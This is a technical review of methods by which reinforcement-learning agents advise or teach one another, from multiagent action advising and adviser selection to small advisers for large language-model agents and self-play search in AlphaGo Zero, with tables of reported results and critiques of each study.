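In *Learning to Teach in Cooperative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Omidshafiei, Kim and colleagues (2018) had agents learn how to teach. Their method, Learning to Coordinate and Teach Reinforcement (LeCTR), gives each agent three policies. One performs the task, one decides whether to ask for advice, and one chooses an action to suggest or gives no advice. The teaching policy receives the student's observation and Q-values, along with the adviser's own Q-values for that observation.

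Training alternates between two phases. In the first phase, the agents learn the task from scratch while advising each other. In the second, the advising policies learn from how well the advice worked. The agents then start the task over with the improved advising policies.

Omidshafiei and colleagues showed that students learn poorly when their teacher's reward is the score they earn by following its advice, although this is the obvious reward to use. In a simple repeated game, teachers with this reward learned to suggest the best action every time. The team scored well while the advice lasted, but the students did poorly alone because they had never explored other actions.

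A teacher's reward should therefore measure what the student has learned. The researchers compared six such measures and chose a simple one, which gives the teacher a reward of 1 when the student's highest Q-value is above a set threshold and 0 otherwise. A more direct measure, the change in the team's performance after each piece of advice, was slow to compute and very noisy.

The experiments used three small games for two agents. In the repeated game, the agents choose between two actions at each of five steps. In Hallway, they must reach opposite goals in a row of 17 squares. Room is a similar game on a 17-by-5 grid. The table gives the team's average return after teaching has ended.

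| Method | Repeated game | Hallway | Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teaching | 2.75 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Importance advising by trained teammates | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| AdHocVisit | 2.49 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| AdHocTD | 1.88 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| LeCTR, rewarded for change in performance | 4.16 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| LeCTR, final version | 4.52 | 0.77 | 0.68 |

AdHocVisit and AdHocTD, which had helped in robot football, had no clear advantage over learning alone in these games. The final version of LeCTR did best in all three, but the researchers chose its reward from six candidates after comparing them on the same games, which probably makes its lead look larger than it would be elsewhere. In Hallway, the other five candidates all did worse than no teaching.

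The learning curves also leave out the teachers' own training, which took several rounds, with the students learning the task from scratch each time. This training is easier to justify if the teachers can be reused. Omidshafiei and colleagues tested whether they could by taking advising policies from one version of Room and using them, without further training, in a version with different starting positions. The area under the learning curve was 68 with these policies and 24 without advice.

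### Working out which advice helped

A learned teacher must work out how much each piece of advice contributed to the student's progress, which is a credit assignment problem. LeCTR made this easier by using simple students that updated their Q-values immediately after each step. But a deep learner usually trains on a random batch of old and new experiences, so an improvement after an update may come from the latest advice, advice from hundreds of steps ago, or the student's own exploration.

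The teacher's reward is also delayed. *Learning Hierarchical Teaching Policies for Cooperative Agents* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2020) used a box-pushing task with episodes of up to 50 steps and trained the students for 600 episodes. A student has to plan over up to 50 steps, but its teacher has to consider the effects of advice over as many as 30,000.

Their method, hierarchical multiagent teaching (HMAT), tests advice on temporary copies of the students:

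1. The agents advise each other for one episode.
2. Each student makes a copy of its policy and trains the copy only on that episode.
3. The copies play for a while without advice, and their total reward becomes the teachers' reward.
4. The real students then train on their full memories, and the teachers update their own policies.

Older advice can't affect the difference between a student and its copy, so the teachers get a clearer signal. In a check against expert policies, this reward correlated at 0.95 with the students' true progress. But the copies are tested immediately, so the teachers may get too little credit for advice that helps only after much more practice.

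HMAT's teachers also give broader advice, suggesting target positions, or sub-goals, instead of individual movements. Each agent has a manager that sets a target every five steps and a worker that moves towards it.

In the first task, two agents had to push a box together, and only one had learned how. The second task had two boxes, one three times as heavy as the other, and each agent knew how to move a different box. Scores closer to zero are better, and a larger area under the learning curve means faster learning.

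| Method | One box, final score | One box, area | Two boxes, final score | Two boxes, area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No teaching | −12.64 | 148 | −44.21 | 1,833 |
| LeCTR with deep students | −14.85 | 81 | −46.07 | 1,739 |
| HMAT without sub-goals | −10.04 | 274 | −39.49 | 2,608 |
| No teaching, with sub-goals | −10.24 | 427 | −31.55 | 4,288 |
| LeCTR with sub-goals | −12.10 | 265 | −38.87 | 2,820 |
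| Rule-based advice with sub-goals | −10.25 | 433 | −29.32 | 4,691 |
| HMAT | −10.10 | 458 | −27.49 | 5,032 |

LeCTR did worse than no teaching when the students were deep learners, both with and without sub-goals. HMAT overcame this problem, but most of its lead over the simplest learners came from the sub-goals. Among agents that all used sub-goals, HMAT increased the area under the learning curve by 7% with one box and 17% with two. It beat rule-based advice by only 6% and 7%. Kim and colleagues counted the copies' episodes as part of the students' training, but not the many earlier training periods that the teachers needed.

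LeCTR and HMAT were both limited to two agents. With more, a student would also have to choose between advisers or combine their suggestions.

### Sharing experience instead of advice

In *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Castagna (2025) has agents share experiences, each consisting of a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. The receiving agent trains on these experiences as if they were its own, so an agent with a poor policy cannot directly override another's choice of action.

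At regular intervals, the method picks one agent as the source, either the one least uncertain about its recent experiences or the one that has performed best. Each of the other agents then selects the experiences that are most unfamiliar to it compared with the source. The uncertainty measure extends the pair of random networks to include the action, reward and next state, because an agent can have visited a state often but tried only one action in it. In a small test, an agent repeated one action 250 times and then switched to another. The extended measure rose at the switch, while the state-only measure stayed flat.

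The largest gain came in a harder version of Half Field Offense, with three attackers against a defender and a goalkeeper. After the first 2,400 episodes, each receiving agent selected 100 experiences every 400 episodes. In the second half of training, the team's scoring rate was up to 2.5 times that of agents that shared nothing. A team advised by trained experts still did better, scoring in half of its test episodes from episode 7,000 onwards. The gap between the two teams had narrowed considerably by episode 20,000.

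Sharing gave smaller gains in Cart-Pole, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and in a game where two teams of predators compete to catch prey. In a simulation of 200 shared taxis in Manhattan, sharing slightly reduced the number of requests served. Four policies each controlled a different part of the city, so experience from one area may not have applied well to another.

### Checking for a shared view of the situation

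An experienced teammate may give poor advice if it faces a different situation. *CCKS* (Zu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with consensus-based communication and knowledge sharing. Each agent uses a neural network to turn its local observation into a code, and training makes the codes of different agents as similar as possible. Agents with similar codes should have a similar view of the overall situation.

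A student sends out its observation, its code and a summary of its Q-values. A teammate answers only if it has seen that observation before, has a preference between actions at least as clear as the student's, and has a Q-value estimate within the student's range. The teammate sends back its probability of choosing each action. The student uses these probabilities to score the actions, giving more weight to teammates with similar codes and clear preferences.

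The student still chooses its own action, but it draws again if that action is among the K lowest-scoring ones. Zu and colleagues call this step "think twice before you leap". The student's reward also rises or falls slightly with the score of its action, which encourages it to agree with its advisers.

Zu and colleagues tested CCKS on several combat scenarios from the strategy game StarCraft II and on Google Research Football, with five runs each. They reported faster learning and better overall performance than four other methods, including AdHocTD and independent Q-learning, in which agents learn without communicating. The paper shows these results as learning curves and does not quantify the gains. Removing any main part of CCKS lowered the win rate in the one StarCraft scenario they used for this test.

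In football, learning was slow and unreliable when K was too small. When K was too large, the agents improved quickly at first but finished with worse results because they explored too little.

### Two agents equally sure of the same mistake

Suppose two attackers have each visited a state 100 times and both prefer a long shot, although a pass would be better. None of these experiments isolates this case, but the rules for giving advice show what would happen.

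With AdHocVisit, each attacker would ask for advice less than 2% of the time. If it did ask, the other would answer 93% of the time and recommend the same bad shot. The two would have little effect on each other, and their confidence would keep them from looking for help elsewhere. Da Silva and colleagues acknowledged that visit counts are a very coarse measure of how good a policy is. The random networks have the same weakness, because an agent can be familiar with a state and still have learned the wrong response to it.

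The bad advice would affect a newcomer more. A newcomer always asks on its first visit, and at least one of the two agents will tell it to shoot with a probability above 99%. If both answer, the vote for shooting is unanimous. If the newcomer visited this state once per episode, it would ask about 13 times before it was confident enough to stop. It would learn from the results that the shot rarely works, but it would learn nothing about the pass. In the robot football experiment, agents without advice made a random move 10% of the time, so the newcomer would probably discover the pass eventually, though later than it would have without the bad advice.

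Sharing experience would not solve the problem if neither attacker had tried the pass, since there would be no record of it to share. But a record of one successful pass could help both attackers, because it includes the actual reward.

A learned teacher could suggest the pass even though its own task policy prefers the shot, if earlier training had taught it to recommend such exploration. LeCTR's reward depends on the student's own Q-values, so it can reward bad teaching when the student overrates the shot. HMAT uses the real rewards its copies receive when they act without advice, which are harder to inflate.

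CCKS could prolong the mistake. The two attackers would pass its checks if they had the same Q-values, and similar codes would give their advice more weight. If the pass had the lowest score and K were 1, a student with a 5% chance of trying it would have to draw it twice in a row, a 0.25% chance. The adjustment to the reward would also favour the shot, because both agents already agree on it.

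## Choosing an adviser and rejecting bad advice

A newcomer that gets the same bad advice from two confident teammates cannot tell that the advice is bad. It could avoid this problem by choosing better advisers or by checking each suggestion before following it. The agent with the highest score is not always the best adviser.

### Good players and good advisers

Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017), in *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*, argued that a move that is right for the adviser can be wrong for the student, because the adviser's Q-values assume that the adviser will also make the later moves. For example, a Pac-Man adviser might run towards ghosts because it plans to eat a power pellet just in time. The ghosts will probably catch a student that takes the first step of this plan and then turns away from the pellet.

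To find out what makes a good adviser, the researchers trained six Pac-Man agents for 1,000 games each. Five used Q-learning and differed only in their discount factor, γ. The sixth used R-learning, which has no discount factor and values an action by how much the rewards that follow it exceed the agent's average reward per step. Each agent then played 500 games alone.

| Agent | Average score | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
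|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, γ = 0.9 | 3,634 | 1,190 | 0.33 |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.05 | 2,754 | 1,133 | 0.44 |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.2 | 2,668 | 1,254 | 0.47 |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.999 | 2,608 | 730 | 0.28 |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.6 | 2,585 | 1,241 | 0.48 |
| R-learning | 2,493 | 698 | 0.28 |

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the average, so a low value means steady scores.

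Each agent then advised new students at every fourth step, up to a budget of 1,000 pieces of advice. The most helpful advisers were the R-learning agent, which had finished last as a player, and the agent with γ = 0.999, which had finished fourth. They were also the two steadiest agents. An adviser with the same discount as the student did not reliably help. Students with γ = 0.2 did significantly worse with a γ = 0.2 adviser than with no advice.

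Fachantidis and colleagues concluded that steadiness matters because sparse advice has to be good whatever the student does next. Their follow-up experiment supports this only weakly. They trained 30 advisers with identical settings and compared each one's record as a player with its students' scores. The students' scores had a correlation of −0.3 with the adviser's coefficient of variation and +0.3 with its average score. The first correlation was barely statistically significant and the second narrowly missed significance, but this small difference is no reason to prefer one measure to the other. Each measure explains less than a tenth of the variation in the students' rankings.

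### Learning when to spend the budget

Fachantidis and colleagues also had the adviser learn when to give advice, so that nobody had to set a threshold by hand as in Torrey and Taylor's methods. Their algorithm, Q-Teaching, gives the adviser a second set of Q-values for just two actions, advising and staying silent. These depend on the student's situation, the remaining budget and how far the student has got in its training. Silence earns nothing, and advice earns

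reward = Q(s, best action) − Q(s, comparison action)

where the Q-values are the adviser's own estimates for the game. In one version, the comparison action is the move the student has announced. In the other, it is the worst move available, which makes the reward equal to state importance. An adviser that spends its last piece of advice on a gap of 50 earns less than one that waits for a gap of 300, so over many training sessions it can learn to hold back.

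The table shows average scores over 1,000 training games for the second version, with the 16-feature and 7-feature students that Torrey and Taylor had used.

| Method | Student announces its move | 16-feature student | 7-feature student |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | no | 1,485 | 3,080 |
| Early advising | no | 1,910 | 3,113 |
| Importance advising | no | 2,027 | 3,162 |
| Q-Teaching | no | 2,048 | 3,116 |
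| Q-Teaching | yes | 2,103 | 3,235 |
| Mistake correcting | yes | 2,086 | 3,430 |

Q-Teaching did about as well as importance advising and clearly worse than mistake correcting with the stronger student. Unlike these older methods, Q-Teaching did not need thresholds tuned for each kind of student. But it first had to practise on 500 students, watching each for 18 to 42 games on average. An earlier learned method, by Zimmer and colleagues, had to watch each student for all 1,000 games and did no better overall.

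### Generalists, accuracy and obedience

Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019), in *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, studied advisers' past experience using a small cleaning task with 53 states. A robot has to wipe both halves of a table with a sponge and move a cup out of the way. It receives a reward of 1 for finishing, −1 for a mistake that ends the attempt, such as trying to pick up the cup while holding the sponge, and −0.01 for every other step. The robot can finish in two ways, one shorter than the other.

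Cruz and colleagues trained 100 agents for 3,000 episodes each and picked out three. One nearly always took the short route and had the highest reward, 0.11 per episode. Another specialised in the long route and had a reward of −0.18. The third, a generalist, used both routes about equally and had a reward of −0.004. The generalist's visits were spread most evenly over the states, with a standard deviation of 948 visits, compared with 1,571 for the short-route specialist. Cruz and colleagues proposed choosing the agent with the lowest standard deviation as the adviser.

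The short-route specialist and the generalist then each advised 100 students at a quarter of their steps. The specialist's students did slightly better than students that learned alone, while the generalist's students learned faster and earned more reward. The specialist had never visited some of the states on the long route, so its Q-values there were still at their random initial values. Students that reached those states got advice no better than a guess. The comparison involves only one adviser of each kind.

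Cruz and colleagues also varied how often the advice was right and how often the student followed it. When 75% of the advice was right, students did not do significantly better than without help. At 80% they still learned much as they would have alone, but at 95% they did about as well as with perfect advice. More frequent advice made little difference, and at 75% accuracy it slightly lowered the students' reward.

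Students were so sensitive to errors in the advice because one wrong action can end an attempt. If a student gets advice on five steps of an attempt, the chance that all five suggestions are right is 77% when the advice is 95% accurate, but only 33% when it is 80% accurate.

When much of the advice was wrong, students that followed it only a quarter of the time did much better than students that always followed it. When the advice was perfect, students that always followed it did best, but those that followed it a quarter of the time still did much better than students without an adviser.

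How accurate advice must be depends on the task. Students in İlhan and colleagues' Enduro experiment benefited from much less accurate advice, probably because a poor steering move seldom ruins a race.

### Choosing among several advisers

A student with several advisers needs a rule for picking one. In *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning* (Mesto and Cruz, 2025), five advisers had learned to walk to the same corner of a 10-by-10 grid under different rewards. The paper reported that students learning this task overwhelmingly picked the adviser trained with the smallest reward for success.

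| Adviser | Reward at the goal | Reward per step | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| High reward | +100 | −0.1 | 1.49% |
| Low penalty | +10 | −0.01 | 5.35% for these three together |
| Balanced | +10 | −0.1 | |
| High penalty | +10 | −1 | |
| Conservative | +5 | −0.05 | 93.16% |

These figures cover 1,250 runs, with advisers that varied in how often they were available and how often they were right. The preference appeared within 100 episodes and held in 24 of the 25 combinations.

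The students always consulted the adviser with the highest total of past rewards, without judging the advice itself. Mesto and Cruz attribute the result to early training, when students mostly wander and collect penalties. An adviser with a small penalty per step loses the least, so students choose it again, it gets credit for their later successes, and its lead becomes permanent. They compare this to risk aversion and suggest that it could make robots favour cautious human teachers.

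Their explanation conflicts with their own table, which gives the low-penalty adviser a smaller penalty and a larger reward at the goal than the conservative one, so the low-penalty adviser should have won. The advisers had also trained from different starting squares and with different amounts of exploration, either of which might have affected the outcome. The shortest path is best under all five reward schemes, so fully trained advisers would give equally good advice. The experiment is better evidence against comparing advisers by totals measured on different scales than for the claim that students prefer caution.

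A second experiment by Mesto and Cruz is more informative about bad advice. The goal moved every ten episodes, and the student always consulted the specialist for the current goal. When the advice was wrong, it was always the worst available move. Students reached the goal 18% of the time without advice, 52% with an adviser that was available 60% of the time and right 60% of the time, and 85% with a perfect adviser. Advice was of little use when either availability or accuracy was below about 60%. Accuracy had a larger effect than availability, as in the cleaning task, but students could tolerate more errors in the grid, where they could usually retrace a wrong step.

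### Language models as advisers

All of these advisers had to learn the task before they could teach it, but a language model can suggest actions based on what it learned from text. In *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making*, Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2025) tested this in CybORG, a simulated company network under attack. An untrained defender has to try harmful actions to learn that they are harmful. With the help of 100 test questions, the researchers chose an adviser from four candidates. It was a small language model already trained by its developers on cybersecurity text.

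The adviser influences the student in two ways. A mask lowers the probability of every action except the recommended one. If the student would have chosen that action 10% of the time and the mask multiplies the other actions' probabilities by 0.1, its probability rises to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.09), or 53%. The student's training also includes a term that penalises it for departing from the adviser's choice. Both influences fade over time, so the student can learn to outperform its adviser.

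Advised students earned more than twice as much reward early in training and reached a good policy about 4,500 episodes sooner. The language model did not entirely remove the need for a trained agent, because it ran so slowly that Tholl and colleagues substituted one already trained on the same network while they worked out how best to deliver advice.

### Whether to buy advice and whether to follow it

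In the BabyAI experiments by Shihab and colleagues, the selective students used value-of-advice gating, in which a student decides at each step whether to buy advice and, separately, whether to act on it.

1. The student picks the move it would make alone and estimates the value of every move, with a lower and an upper bound.
2. A second model predicts which answers the adviser might give and how likely each one is, including an answer that the student can't read.
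3. For each possible answer, the student works out what it would actually do. It would follow the advice only if the suggested move passes a safety check and looks at least as good as its own.
4. It averages the values of these decisions and subtracts the value of acting without asking. The result, Δ, is the expected benefit of a call.
5. It subtracts an error margin, β, and buys advice only if Δ − β is at least the price of a call and some budget remains.
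6. When the answer arrives, the student applies the safety check again. The lower bound for the suggested move must be no more than a tolerance, ε, below the highest upper bound for any move.

In an invented example, a student is exploring and about to walk forward, an action it values at 0.40. It expects the adviser to say "left" with a probability of 50%, "forward" with 30%, and something unreadable with 20%. It values "left" at 0.60 and would walk forward in the other two cases, so the average with advice is 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.50, and Δ is 0.10. With a margin of 0.03 and a penalty of 0.05 for asking, the student asks for advice.

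Suppose the advice is "left", which has a lower bound of 0.50, and the highest upper bound for any move is 0.65. The student accepts the advice if ε is 0.2, because 0.50 is above 0.65 − 0.2 = 0.45, and rejects it if ε is 0.1. If the bounds are correct, an accepted move is at most ε worse than the best one.

The penalty for calling an adviser reduced calls, as intended. On the task of walking to an object, students made 4.16 calls per episode with no penalty, 0.56 with a penalty of 0.01 per call, and none with a penalty of 0.05. In a small artificial problem where the researchers could compute the true value of a call, students got 47% of the benefit of perfect advice with 0.12 calls per episode, compared with 7.8 calls for students that always asked.

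With real language models, most of the refinements did not help. Students that called the adviser the same number of times, but at random moments, did just as well in three of the four combinations of task and adviser. It is also doubtful that the safety check was useful. When the researchers corrupted some of the answers, students still accepted about 47% of the corrupted ones and rejected about a third of the correct ones. With half of the answers corrupted, switching the check off slightly raised the students' scores.

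The error margin had a similar weakness. The version with a mathematical guarantee was 2.14, so large that students never bought any advice. The version that worked in practice was about 0.002 but had no such guarantee. It was meant to cover the true error 90% of the time, but in the cases that mattered, when the student expected a benefit, it did so only 47% of the time. A revised margin reached 85%. In another test, students that had already mastered a task still bought about 90 pieces of advice they did not need.

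One problem is that the student judges every suggestion by its own value estimates, which the adviser's answer does not change. An inexperienced student may reject a good move because it has not yet learned the move's value.

### Small advisers for large agents

Several papers from late 2026 reverse the arrangement by having a small model advise a much larger one. Companies often sell access to a language model without letting customers retrain it, but customers can adapt it to a task by training a separate adviser and leaving the large model's parameters fixed. The adviser helps the large model during use, which isn't teaching in Da Silva and colleagues' sense, but the same questions arise about when to give advice and what advice to give.

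Agrawal, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *ADVISD*, trained 8-billion-parameter advisers for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Before each of the agent's responses, the adviser reads the conversation so far and either writes advice or outputs a marker for no advice.

The adviser's first training signal is the agent's final score. The agent attempts each task several times, and the adviser becomes more likely to repeat what it wrote in the better attempts. This gives every piece of advice in an attempt the same credit, even if it was useless. The second signal comes from another language model, which reviews imperfect attempts and proposes corrections to up to five of the adviser's decisions. A copy of the adviser reads these corrections, and the adviser, which does not see them, learns to give the advice that the copy would give.

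Some corrections are not worth learning. Suppose an agent searches for flights well but guesses the passenger's identification number when booking. Advice to look up the number would fix the failure, but better advice about searching would not. ADVISD therefore compares the probability the adviser assigns to the agent's actual response with and without the adviser's advice. If the difference is small, the advice probably had little effect, and ADVISD skips the correction. If the adviser gave no advice and the reviewer judges that it should have, ADVISD always keeps the correction.

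The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on BFCL-v3, a test of using software tools over several turns, averaged over three training runs.

| Adviser | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 54.9 |
| A second copy of the same large model | 59.2 | 60.4 |
| Small model, untrained | 56.1 | 54.2 |
| Small model, trained on final scores only | 61.4 | 58.9 |
| The same, plus randomly chosen corrections | 62.9 | 60.6 |
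| ADVISD | 67.8 | 63.1 |

The untrained adviser slightly hurt performance. Choosing the right corrections helped more than adding corrections at random. Leaving out the corrections to silence lowered scores by 0.6 to 1.7 points across this test and a second one, EnvScaler. An adviser trained for one of the two large models also helped the other, though less than an adviser trained for that other model.

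Advice could still do harm on unfamiliar tasks. In a test of telecom customer service, Gemini's success rate fell from 91.5% to 83.6% when another copy of Gemini advised it. The ADVISD adviser avoided that loss, but on one set of multi-step tasks, Claude scored 1.7 points lower with its advice than without it.

In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026) trained an adviser using only the final result of each task, but assigned credit more precisely. Their method, Caddie, stops an agent partway through a task and has the adviser write 16 different comments. The agent then continues from that point once with each comment, and the adviser learns from which attempts succeeded. After training, the agent decides when to ask for advice, up to three times per task.

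The table shows success rates for advisers with 4 billion parameters. Polezhaev and colleagues trained one on MuSiQue, where the agent combines facts from several passages to answer a question, and another on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. Both learned by advising Qwen3-4B. The last three rows show the MuSiQue adviser's results on tasks it had not trained on, two in customer service and one in web research.

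| Task | Agent | No adviser | Untrained adviser | Trained adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | Qwen3-4B | 21.6 | 23.3 | 46.9 |
| MuSiQue | Kimi K3 | 38.6 | 34.4 | 51.0 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3-4B | 23.8 | 20.2 | 49.7 |
| τ³ Retail | Qwen3.8-27B | 50.3 | 53.8 | 59.1 |
| τ³ Airline | Qwen3.8-27B | 74.4 | 74.4 | 75.6 |
| DeepDive | Qwen3.8-27B | 48.8 | 46.1 | 44.5 |

The gains were largest on the tasks the advisers had trained on. In DeepDive, the smaller agent tended to stop searching too soon and gained most from suggestions about what to look for. The larger agent tended to keep searching after it had found the answer, and gained most when the adviser told it to stop. An adviser trained with the smaller agent may therefore have learned to give the wrong kind of advice for the larger one.

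Training the agent itself, when possible, works about as well as training an adviser. Training Qwen3-4B directly on MuSiQue raised its success rate to 49.7%, and adding an adviser trained for this improved agent raised it to 63.6%. The method also suits only tasks that take many steps. If a problem can be solved in one step, the adviser may learn to solve it and give the agent the answer.

In *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation*, Koyluoglu (2026) trains an adviser without reinforcement learning. The agent first attempts each training task under several strategies, and a program records the best-scoring one as the task's label. If no strategy beats the agent's normal behaviour, the label is "change nothing", so the adviser learns not to interfere without reason. A language model that has seen the correct answers then adds instructions from a fixed list, and the adviser learns to predict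 both the label and these instructions from the task alone.

On FrontierFinance, a set of 220 research questions for investors, this raised the share of grading criteria that a commercial agent met from 52.9% to 56.6%. The cost per question rose from $0.93 to $1.14. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, a small agent made a perfect purchase 23.2% of the time with advice and 3.8% of the time without it. Each figure comes from a single evaluation.

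The small agent needed exact instructions. Telling it which size button to click helped a lot, but telling it to inspect all the option buttons did not. In a test of writing database queries, advice raised accuracy only from 40.0% to 43.1%. When advice hurt, the agent had usually applied an instruction to a case it didn't fit. The commercial agent, which uses a much stronger model, gained mostly from general reminders, such as covering every company named in the question. Koyluoglu suggests that a stronger agent can better decide when general advice applies.

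### Advice that comes with reasons

An adviser can help the student decide whether to follow its advice by explaining when that advice applies. *Explainable Action Advising for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) converts the adviser's neural network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. With each suggestion, the student also receives the questions and answers that led to it. For example, the adviser might suggest going left because a ghost is close and the left exit is clear.

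The student stores this path and reuses the advice wherever the same conditions hold, even if the rest of the state differs. It gradually rebuilds the parts of the tree it needs and relies on them less as its own policy improves.

In Pac-Man, where every game started from the same position, students quickly reached the adviser's score with a budget of ten pieces of advice. In robot football, explanations made only a slight difference. The hardest test was a search-and-rescue game in which an engineer clears rubble so that a medic can reach the victims. With 14 rooms, students matched their adviser after about 6,000 episodes. A method in which the adviser learns how to teach took nearly 12,000, but it ran so slowly that the researchers tried it only once.

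The explanations also let a student reject advice. Guo and colleagues trained an adviser in a building without rubble and had it teach students in a building with rubble. When a student entered a blocked room and rubble was not among the adviser's reasons, the student ignored the advice and followed its own policy. These students learned to play optimally within 10,000 episodes. Students that started from scratch, or from a copy of the adviser's network, did not do so consistently.

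Unlike the safety check in value-of-advice gating, this test does not depend on the student's value estimates, so even a beginner can apply it. But it catches only advice that overlooks something new. The two football attackers that prefer a long shot could explain their choice using only features the newcomer knows, such as the distance to the goal and the goalkeeper's position, and the newcomer would accept their advice. The student also needs to know which features its adviser has never encountered. In the rescue game, the researchers supplied that information.

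## Self-play and search as teachers in games

A student can test a move without an outside adviser if it can work out what the move leads to. In a board game, the rules fix the result of every move, so a program can try thousands of continuations before it chooses. The move it picks after searching is usually better than its first guess, and it can train on the difference. The search then acts as an adviser that is available in every state. This isn't inter-agent teaching in the strict sense, because the search relies on the student's own network, but it can correct errors that peers would miss. For example, two football attackers that both overrate a long shot can only confirm each other's mistake, whereas a search would also try the pass and simulate what follows.

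### Expert iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, named this method expert iteration. The teacher is a search procedure, and the student is a neural network that picks moves without looking ahead. Each round has four steps:

1. The student plays against itself, which produces a set of positions.
2. The teacher searches from each position and records which moves it favours.
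3. The student trains to predict the teacher's record.
4. The improved student guides the next round of searches, which makes the teacher stronger too.

An adviser with a fixed policy has less to offer as its student catches up, but this teacher improves along with the student.

The search procedure was Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one simulation at a time. In each simulation, the program follows a path down the tree, favoring moves that have done well so far or that it has rarely tried. At the end of the path, it adds a new position and estimates who will win from there. It then uses that estimate to update the average value of every move along the path. After the last simulation, the program plays the move it visited most often.

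Anthony and colleagues tested the method on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. They first trained one student to predict the move the search chose and another to predict the share of search visits each move received. Both failed to predict the chosen move about 47% of the time, but the student trained on visit shares was stronger by 50 Elo points, enough to win about 57% of games between them. Visit shares show when two moves are nearly equal, so the student can concentrate on positions where the choice matters, which is also the purpose of state importance in action advice.

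With more training data, the student alone won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned from. When the student guided that search, the combination beat the plain search in 97% of games. Guidance halved the search's speed, but giving the plain search twice as many simulations raised its win rate only to 56%. After further rounds, the program won 75% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion program, with 10,000 simulations per move on each side. Anthony and colleagues could not test against a later, stronger version of MoHex.

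### From visit counts to a training target

DeepMind developed the same idea independently for Go. In 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, presented AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play. Its network looks at a position and outputs a probability p for each move and a value v, which runs from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. At each step down the tree, a simulation takes the move with the highest

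Q + k × p × √(visits to all moves) / (1 + visits to this move)

Here Q is the average value of the positions reached through the move so far, and k is a constant that controls exploration. At first the choice of move depends mostly on the network's probabilities. As visits build up, the second term shrinks and the choice depends mostly on Q, the result of looking ahead.

Suppose a position has three legal moves, and the network rates A highest, but B leads to better positions according to the search. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move, and early in a game the training target for each move was its share of the search's visits.

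| Move | Network's probability | Visits | Target | Target minus probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 320 | 0.20 | −0.40 |
| B | 0.30 | 1,200 | 0.75 | +0.45 |
| C | 0.10 | 80 | 0.05 | −0.05 |

Training then reduces this loss:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ target × ln p + c‖θ‖²

The result z is +1 if the player to move wins the game and −1 if that player loses. The sum runs over all moves, and the last term discourages large network weights θ. In the example, the sum adds 1.12, and would add 0.69 if the network matched the targets exactly. If the network valued the position at 0.2 and the player won, the first term would add 0.64. Training corrects each move's score in proportion to the last column of the table, so B's score rises most.

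The first term helps guard against a shared mistake by tying the network to the real results of games. Random noise added to the network's probabilities at the start of each search also helps, because it makes the search more likely to try moves it would otherwise neglect. As a further safeguard, a new network replaced the old one as the source of training games only if it won more than 55% of 400 test games.

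### Comparison with programs that began from human games

AlphaGo Lee, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict the moves of human experts. AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 after three days of training and 4.9 million games against itself. This result provides little evidence about the value of human data, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design, which alone added more than 1,000 Elo points.

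Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the new design to predict human moves. At first it played better than the self-taught program, which overtook it within 24 hours but remained worse at predicting human moves. They then trained a larger AlphaGo Zero for 40 days and compared it with AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning algorithm but started from human games.

| Program | Started from human games | Elo rating |
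|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | no | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | no | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against Master. Human examples were therefore unnecessary in Go, though it is less clear that they did harm, because Master also used handcrafted features. The last row shows how far the network remained behind the search that taught it. Even after 40 days of training, the network needed search to play at a superhuman level.

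DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), gave a practical reason for doing without human knowledge, which is that it may be too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable. People still supplied the rules, including which moves are legal, what position follows each move and who has won. A successor, AlphaZero, also reached superhuman strength in chess and shogi (*Policy Gradient Search*, 2019), whose rules are equally exact.

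### Kickstarting from an earlier agent

Where exact search is impractical, an agent left over from earlier work can advise in every state instead. Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018), in *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*, let the student act for itself and ran a finished teacher network on everything the student saw. They added a term to the student's usual loss:

loss = reinforcement learning loss − λ × Σ teacher's probability × ln(student's probability)

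The sum runs over the available actions, and the weight λ sets how strongly the student is pushed to imitate the teacher. Suppose the teacher would go left 90% of the time. With λ = 1, the added term is 0.33 for a student that also goes left 90% of the time and 2.08 for one that goes right 90% of the time. The second student incurs the extra penalty of 1.76 even if going right is better, so λ has to fall for the student to surpass its teacher.

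The experiments used 30 tasks in three-dimensional worlds, such as finding the way through mazes, and scored agents on a scale where 100 represents human performance. A small network that had reached 39.7 taught a larger one.

| Teacher's weight, λ | Score after 1 billion frames | Score after 10 billion frames |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 31.1 | 51.9 |
| 1 throughout | 40.0 | 41.2 |
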